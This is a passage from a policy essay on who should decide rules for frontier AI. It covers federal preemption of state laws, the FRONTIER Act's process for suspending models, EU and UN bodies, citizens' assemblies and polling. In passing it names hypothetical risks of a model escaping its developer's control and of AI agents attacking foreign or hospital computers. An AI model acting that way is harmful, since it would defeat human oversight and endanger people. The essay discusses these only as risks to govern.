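The main fear about a national law is that it will be too weak and stop states from doing better. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the present floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze on state laws.

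The wording of a preemption clause matters a great deal. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expects courts to consider a state law's practical effects as well as its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain pig meat because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which a federal statute reserved for the federal government. By the same reasoning, a state rule on children's chatbots might be preempted under the June draft if companies could obey it only by retraining their models.

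The July bill was much narrower, but it could still have blocked better state rules. One clause let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold for frontier models but not lower it. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing to build an equally dangerous model. Federal law could have stopped a state from requiring audits of dangerous models below the threshold, even though the federal official had no power to cover them.

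Bullock opposed the June draft as written but thinks the states are a poor substitute for the federal government. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Because each company pays its own auditor, he expects auditors to compete to give companies the least trouble. California can do little about a company that publishes a very thin safety framework, as he says xAI does. A federal agency that could license auditors and set minimum standards could deal with both problems. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the office that tests models, which now gets $15 million (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)).

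This is a good reason to have a federal agency, but it does not require preempting state laws. An agency that set minimum federal standards would build the same expertise, and states could still act if it was underfunded or its leaders lost interest. The sponsors may need preemption to win Republican votes, but in that case it should be judged as a concession made to pass the bill.

Another argument for letting the federal government decide is that California's laws can in effect govern the whole country, though only about one in nine Americans live there and voters in other states have no say in them. Many frontier developers are based in California, and a company will not usually train a separate model for each state. A federal minimum standard doesn't solve this, because the strictest large state can still set terms for everyone.

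The Supreme Court has largely accepted this kind of influence when Congress has not acted. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. The influence matters more for some rules than others. Requiring developers to publish a safety framework places almost no burden on people in Ohio and may protect them. But if California could delay a model's release for a year, it would be deciding for the whole country, and Congress would have a much better claim to do that.

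### President, Congress, agency or court

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock leaves open whether the decision was justified, but objects that officials improvised it under powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. A president's officials, unlike Congress, can act within days, but an improvised order gives other developers little idea of what to avoid.

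The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have divided the decision among several parts of the government. Congress would have defined the danger in advance as a present or impending risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The risk would have counted only if it arose in a listed way, such as the model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An independent assessor who found such a risk at one of the largest developers would have had to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

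The secretary could then suspend the model's training, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. The bill would also have made this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

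This is a sensible design for stopping a model, and it would have made an order like the one in June harder to improvise. It does much less to prevent a secretary from failing to act. The secretary would not need the agreement of the department's own AI official, and could choose to do nothing after an assessor's warning. The summary says a developer could challenge an order in court, but mentions no way for people in danger to challenge a refusal to issue one. The courts would therefore guard against needless suspensions but not against reckless inaction, which is probably more dangerous.

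The leaders of an independent agency might be less afraid to act, because the president could not easily dismiss them. But voters would find such an agency harder to hold to account, and the White House opposes any new AI regulator. Meanwhile, an existing agency, the Federal Trade Commission, has tried to settle the dispute with the states. In July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal law already displaces state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

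Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington state, has proposed requiring AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years, while a new federal authority would approve smaller companies (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). Voters would know whom to blame for each approval. But American state legislatures granted company charters one at a time in the early nineteenth century, and they mostly replaced that system with general laws, partly because it encouraged favours and bribes. A legislature is better suited to setting rules for all companies than to approving them individually.

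Within Congress, responsibility for AI is also divided among committees. As a single bill, the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A select committee, which the House sets up for a particular subject, could look at AI as a whole. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had not ruled one out by October, but some Democrats who expect to lead existing committees were trying to stop it because their committees would lose influence, Lau and colleagues report. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not given a view.

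The committee leaders have an interest in keeping their power, but they have a reasonable argument against a select committee. Select committees usually investigate and hold hearings, and cannot send bills to the floor unless the chamber gives them that power. Without it, a select committee would add a ninth committee to the eight. Granting the power could speed up legislation, but it would also leave companies with only one small group of politicians to win over.

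President Trump has made his own attempt at a single body, the Super Intelligence Force, and on 4 October 2026 he chose Jay Clayton to lead it (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, October 2026). Its report is due about a month after the new Congress meets. A body led by an intelligence chief can see classified evidence that most legislators cannot, which may help Congress write a better law. But the force answers to the president, who can ignore its advice or close it, and it cannot create legal duties for developers without an act of Congress.

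### People with no vote in Washington or Beijing

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, where about a fifth of the world's people live. The other four-fifths have no vote in either country, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their own government out. If everyone affected by a decision should at least be heard, then most of the people who should be heard about frontier AI have no representative in either government.

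American decisions also determine who else can build frontier models, because much of the world's AI runs on chips that American companies designed. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. In November the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting computing power on restricted chips in other countries. Governments whose data centres lose customers as a result can complain to Washington but have no vote on the rule.

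The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents and test a model itself or have independent experts do so. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The EU's Court of Justice can review and cancel the fine.

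Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power over newer models depends on companies wanting European customers. If a developer keeps a model out of Europe, an attacker elsewhere could still use it against Europeans, who may then be exposed to its dangers without getting its benefits. The Commission also has little power over a model that a company uses only in its own California offices.

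EU rules can also affect people who had no part in making them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that companies often follow EU rules worldwide because one product is cheaper to make than two. An American may therefore use a model that its developer changed to satisfy the European Commission. She has no vote in the EU, just as a voter in Ohio has no vote in California, but Congress can overrule California and can't overrule the EU.

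### What Washington, Beijing and the UN have agreed

The governments of the United States and China could together regulate most frontier developers. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026).

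A channel for communicating about incidents could be valuable if one country's AI agents attacked computers in the other and its government had to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack. But the channel would not limit what either country's companies may build. Even regular talks would not bind any developer until one of the governments turned their agreements into domestic rules.

The talks also affect what each country is willing to do alone. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. A limit that both governments could verify would weaken that argument. Two governments would also be deciding how to handle a risk to everyone else, much as the United States and the Soviet Union once agreed between themselves how many nuclear weapons to keep.

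The United Nations has the widest membership but the least power over AI developers. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individual experts and write a yearly report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, and left out military uses of AI. Governments, companies and others can discuss the findings at the dialogue, and the Assembly scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can order a test, stop a model or fine a company. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against them.

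The panel may still be useful to countries without their own experts, since they would otherwise have to rely on what American and Chinese companies tell them. Only the UN Security Council can bind all member states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could not impose a rule on either.

### Reach without accountability

| Who decides | Which developers it can bind | Who can remove the people deciding |
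|---|---|---|
| California's legislature | Those that do business in California | Californian voters |
| Congress | Those that operate in the United States | American voters |
| The US president's officials | The same, within the powers Congress has given | The president, and voters only through him |
| The European Commission | Those that offer models in the EU | The European Parliament, by a two-thirds vote |
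| The US and Chinese governments together | Most frontier developers | American voters, for one side only |
| The UN panel and dialogue | None | Member states |

No institution on this list can both bind most frontier developers and answer to most of the people those developers affect. A world parliament might do both, but nobody is about to set one up, and it would raise fears of concentrated power. For now, it makes sense to divide decisions by how far their effects spread. A rule on how employers in Colorado use hiring software mostly affects people there, so Colorado has the best claim to make it. An order to suspend a frontier model affects the whole country and many people abroad, so no single state should issue it.

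Congress has the best claim to make the basic rules for American developers, because its laws can cover all of them and voters can replace its members. Its claim would be better if it kept stronger state laws in force, which give people some protection if a federal agency fails, and if foreigners had some part in the process. Under the July bill, state attorneys general could ask to receive reports of serious incidents. The bill's summary doesn't mention a similar option for foreign governments, although an American model could break into a hospital's computers in Nairobi as easily as in Boston. Congress could let the governments of affected countries receive these reports without giving them any power over American companies.

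## Can the public decide directly?

Voters can replace members of Congress, but a candidate who shares a voter's views on frontier AI may disagree with her about everything else. Some companies and governments have therefore asked the public directly about AI.

How much power this gives people depends on what happens to their answers. Suppose a company is deciding whether its chatbot may try to change users' political opinions. It could survey people and then do as it likes. A stricter rule would make it respond to their objections with reasons, though it could still reject them. People can bind the company only if it must adopt their decision.

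### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, selected by lot, who study a question and recommend an answer. Usually a government sets the question and an independent organisation runs the meetings. The organisers invite many people at random. From those who accept, they draw a group that resembles the population in features such as age, sex, region and education. Over several weekends, the members hear from experts and campaigners with conflicting views, discuss the evidence in small groups, and vote on recommendations.

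Members selected by lot don't need donors or votes, and they get more time to study a question than most voters have. But whoever sets the question limits what they can consider, and the choice of experts can influence what they conclude. A small assembly can also miss a minority. If organisers picked 150 people completely at random, a group that made up 1% of the population, or about 4.5 million people in the EU, would have about a 22% chance of having no member.

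In Ireland, an assembly recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, but voters made the decision, with about two-thirds agreeing in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 citizens "without filter", but he rejected some of them and parliament weakened others. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay in the magazine Noema, the political theorist Hélène Landemore cites both countries as evidence that the method works. The French case also shows how easily a government can break a promise to follow an assembly's advice.

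### Six levels of democracy

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) offer a scale for how much power an organisation has handed over. They modelled it on the levels used for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. Their example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

| Level | Who has the power | Example: rules on AI persuasion |
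|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone | Managers write the rules |
| 1 | The company seeks advice when it wants to | An assembly makes recommendations, and managers decide what to do with them |
| 2 | The public's decision applies unless the company uses a veto procedure fixed in advance | An assembly writes the rules, and the company can amend or veto them only through that procedure |
| 3 | The public's decision is binding if it is feasible | The assembly's rules apply as written |
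| 4 | A set condition automatically starts a binding process | An assembly has to meet before the company deploys a new model |
| 5 | The public also controls when and how these processes happen | Public bodies decide what should lead to new rules |

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews what people may post on the company's social networks, is at level 4 when it rules on a single post, because Meta has to comply, but at level 1 when it gives broader policy advice. Meta did not design the board to represent the public, so a high level does not by itself make a decision democratic. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess separately whether participants are representative, are well informed and have time to think. They warn that giving a badly run process more power can bind an organisation to a bad decision.

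They think the case for handing over power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who cannot reasonably avoid its effects, and when those effects are large enough to justify the trouble. One of their examples is deciding how safe an increasingly capable model must be before release. An assembly could reasonably help with that, since it involves a value judgement about how much risk to accept, but it could not replace the staff who have to respond to an alert within half an hour.

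### What companies and governments have tried

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in technology, recruited about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution" for a chatbot. The constitution is a list of principles that the developer uses in part of the model's training. In the project, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants proposed principles and voted on each other's, but they did not meet to hear evidence or discuss the principles as an assembly would. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded some of the principles and used the resulting list to train a research model. According to Landemore, this model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of a model trained on the company's own principles.

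Anthropic later used one clause from the public's list to train a model that it released. Ovadya and colleagues place the project at level 1. The project might have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the principles, and level 3 if it had promised to adopt them. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Landemore reports that a small internal team wrote it with input from outside experts and Claude, but not from the wider public.

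OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of finding out how people wanted AI to behave. Some used structured public discussions, and others had communities look for faults in a model. Because the teams were testing methods of consultation, even a very successful team would not have decided anything about OpenAI's models. Landemore, who advised the programme, says the programme never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

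Meta has come closer to a citizens' assembly. In 2022, it brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. It held two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 participants. Their subjects included how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep users' data. Meta used the results as advice, so these forums were also at level 1.

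The European Commission finished a more recent exercise in November 2026. It selected about 150 people at random from all 27 member states. They met three times over three months and made 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy. AI was one of several topics, along with media literacy and crisis preparedness. The Commission will use the recommendations to "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. It is too early to tell whether they will change any policy.

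| Exercise | Who set the question | Who could ignore the answer | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Anthropic | 1 |
| Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | OpenAI set the theme, and the teams chose their questions | OpenAI | At most 1 |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | Meta | Meta | 1 |
| EU citizens' panel, 2026 | European Commission | European Commission | 1 |

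(The levels for OpenAI's programme and the EU panel apply the definitions of Ovadya and colleagues, who did not rate either one.)

### Can an imperfect start be corrected?

The Odyssean Institute, a group that promotes citizen deliberation, argues that such exercises leave power with the companies. It compares OpenAI's programme to market research because the results had no connection to the company's decisions about what to release. It also objects that Anthropic's participants could influence only one part of the training and had to accept everything else about the model as given.

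The institute also complains that participants in the Anthropic project gave poor answers, such as "AI should be more convenient", which suggests that nobody had explained the task to them properly. This is fair, but the institute also criticises the statement that the model should say when it doesn't know something, which is a good instruction. People don't need to understand how a chatbot works to know how they want it to respond to them, but they would need much more preparation to judge whether a model is safe to release.

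Landemore responds to worries about such exercises by arguing that an imperfect start can be corrected. Men wrote most early democratic constitutions and left women out, but later generations extended those constitutions to women rather than discarding them. She therefore wants AI companies to begin with a worldwide consultation through their chatbots, which could produce a draft statement of what people want from AI within months. People would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their results to a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the draft.

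She admits that the chatbots could distort the results. The Economist compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models often had more extreme values than the average respondent. If such models summarised millions of opinions, they might lose much of the variety.

Landemore's comparison with early constitutions answers complaints about who takes part better than it answers the complaint about power. Women won the vote because they could organise, protest and put pressure on legislatures that had the authority to change the law. People left out of a company's consultation have no comparable way to demand a place, and the company can stop consulting. Anthropic's new constitution shows that one consultation does not necessarily lead to a larger one. Landemore doesn't expect her global statement to be legally binding, but she hopes it will gain moral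 weight over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

Ovadya and colleagues defend starting with companies anyway on the practical ground that a company can act faster than a legislature and can operate across borders. This argument would be stronger if a company committed in advance to level 2 or above. For example, it could promise to follow an assembly's rules on political persuasion for two years unless its board published reasons for a veto.

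### Challenging a decision instead of making it

The public could have real influence without taking part in each decision if people outside a company could challenge its decisions and those in charge had to respond. Cohen and Suzor (2024) call this contestability in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. They want it in addition to public consultation, because companies tend to consult people late and on narrow questions, and an apparent consensus can hide the fact that some people were never invited.

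Suppose a developer announces that its chatbot will no longer discuss doses of medicine. An assembly of 150 people might not include anyone with a rare disease, or might never consider the chatbot's answers about doses. Under a contestable system, a patients' group could object that its members rely on these answers. The developer would have to publish its reasons, and an independent body could order it to reconsider.

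Cohen and Suzor name three conditions for this to work. First, people need to be able to organise, because a single patient rarely has the time or expertise to take on a large company. Public money could help representative groups do this, as could a legal right to bring complaints on their members' behalf. Second, powers must be separate, so that the people who made a decision don't judge complaints against it. An ombudsman or court could judge them, but a committee of the company's own directors would be a poor substitute. Finally, people need independent information, for instance from outside audits, because they can't challenge what they don't know about.

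Outsiders currently have little chance to do any of this. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose its October 2026 return to training until three weeks later. The official summary of the July FRONTIER Act mentions a right to challenge suspension decisions only for developers.

US air-quality law is a better model, because outside groups can ask a judge to enforce its review deadlines. An AI law could require a developer to give 30 days' notice before releasing a much more capable model, and let qualified groups ask a regulator for a review during that time.

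The notice period matters because a successful challenge to a release is of little use once people have downloaded the model. But competitors could pay for challenges to slow each other down, and a delay might keep a useful model from people who need it, so the regulator would need the power to reject weak complaints quickly. Contestability also doesn't determine who should make the original decision, so it works best as a check on an institution that already has a good claim to decide.

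### What voters said about AI in November 2026

In an NBC exit poll for the midterm elections, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in how they voted for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, split this into 23% "crucial" and 33% "major". The sample was probably very large, since ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) lists about 79,500 respondents for some questions in the national poll and about half as many for others.

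A large sample doesn't make the answer clear. A voter worried about her electricity bill and one worried about losing control of superintelligent AI could both have called the issue crucial, but no single law would satisfy both. Voters could name as many major factors as they liked. In the full exit poll results from CBS News (2026), about nine in ten named corruption and about nine in ten named the cost of living, while the economy and the state of democracy came first when voters had to pick one issue.

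Votes for Congress are also a poor guide to what people think about AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed building a data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

In some places the public did decide directly. Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, and backed nearly all of them, although news organisations' counts differ slightly. Some measures only advised officials, while others imposed bans or limits on energy use. Some required voters' approval before anyone could build a data centre. This resembles level 4 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, because a plan to build would automatically lead to a binding vote.

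A local vote is a good way to decide on a data centre because the neighbours bear much of the noise and the cost of the power lines. But it gives them no control over the models that run there, since a company can move the computers to another state. If a town could veto a model, a few thousand people would decide for everyone who might use it or be harmed by it.

### Why a majority for regulation can't choose a bill

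*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think the government urgently needs to regulate AI, but that few agree on what to do first or who should do it. Asking the public about regulation in general can't resolve this disagreement, because people who want incompatible laws can all say they support regulation.

Congress, for example, may have to choose between the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would displace some state laws, and Lori Trahan's revision, which would keep the stronger ones. Suppose that voters have these preferences (the numbers are invented):

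| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | Keep stronger state laws | Displace state laws | No federal law |
| 38% | Displace state laws | No federal law | Keep stronger state laws |
| 20% | No federal law | Keep stronger state laws | Displace state laws |

The 38% want a single set of rules and would rather have no federal law than one that adds duties on top of the states' laws. The 20% want to leave AI to the states. If a pollster asked whether Congress should regulate frontier AI, the first two groups would say yes, a majority of 80%.

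Suppose 62% of voters prefer a federal law that keeps stronger state laws to one that displaces them, 80% prefer a federal law that displaces them to no federal law, and 58% prefer no federal law to one that keeps them. Whichever option Congress chose, a majority would prefer another. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Real voters may not be divided this way, but we couldn't tell from a poll showing 80% support for regulation.

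The wording of a poll can also hide what people would have to give up for a policy. *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from 15 and 16 September 2026, asked, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Of those polled, 76% chose safety, 12% chose innovation and 11% were not sure, with a margin of error of four percentage points. Majorities of both parties chose safety, so the result is not just a reaction against the president. But respondents did not have to say what they would give up for safety, and some might have answered differently if the question had mentioned a two-year delay to a new cancer drug.

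A better poll would describe two bills and their likely costs, but many people would still be hearing about them for the first time. An assembly could spend several weekends comparing the same two bills. Its members would then be better informed than most voters, so their views might no longer match the public's.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing AI that would greatly outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could do this safely and controllably. Developers would therefore need public support to go ahead, whereas now they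 can proceed unless a government stops them.

As far as polls can show, the second condition is not met in the United States. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters in a study opposed companies building superintelligent AI. It is much less clear what would show that the condition had been met, because the statement does not define "strong" or specify which public it refers to.

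A bare majority of Americans is about 2% of the world's population, yet a superintelligent system could affect everyone. A worldwide vote would be fairer, but nobody has the authority to hold one, and some governments would not let their people vote freely. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to include citizens' assemblies in international talks, published recommendations in July 2026 for the next UN dialogue on AI. Such assemblies could show what people in different countries object to, but they could not consent on behalf of people who did not take part.

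Polls would be weak evidence of buy-in even within one country. Opinions can change quickly, and companies that wanted a yes could spend heavily on persuading people. A chatbot consultation like the one Landemore proposes would be especially open to their influence, because the same companies would run it. People would also need specific details to judge, such as who would build the system, what it would be for, how its developers would test it and who could shut it down.

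A more convincing test would start with a legislature publishing a specific proposal. An assembly chosen by lot could then question its supporters and critics in public, and a referendum could follow, with, say, 60% of the vote needed for approval. The United States has never held a national referendum, so Congress would have to find another way to let voters decide, or make the decision itself after an election in which candidates had taken clear positions. A second vote at least a year later would help show that support was lasting.

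Someone who expects superintelligent AI to cure diseases could object that these requirements might never be met, and that people would die waiting. The signatories could answer that those who want permission to impose a risk on everyone else should have to make the case for it. This answer is strongest if the risk is as large as the signatories believe, which their other condition addresses. Voters can decide whether to accept a risk, but their approval cannot make the system safer, so a yes vote would not be enough while scientists still disagreed about whether anyone could control it.
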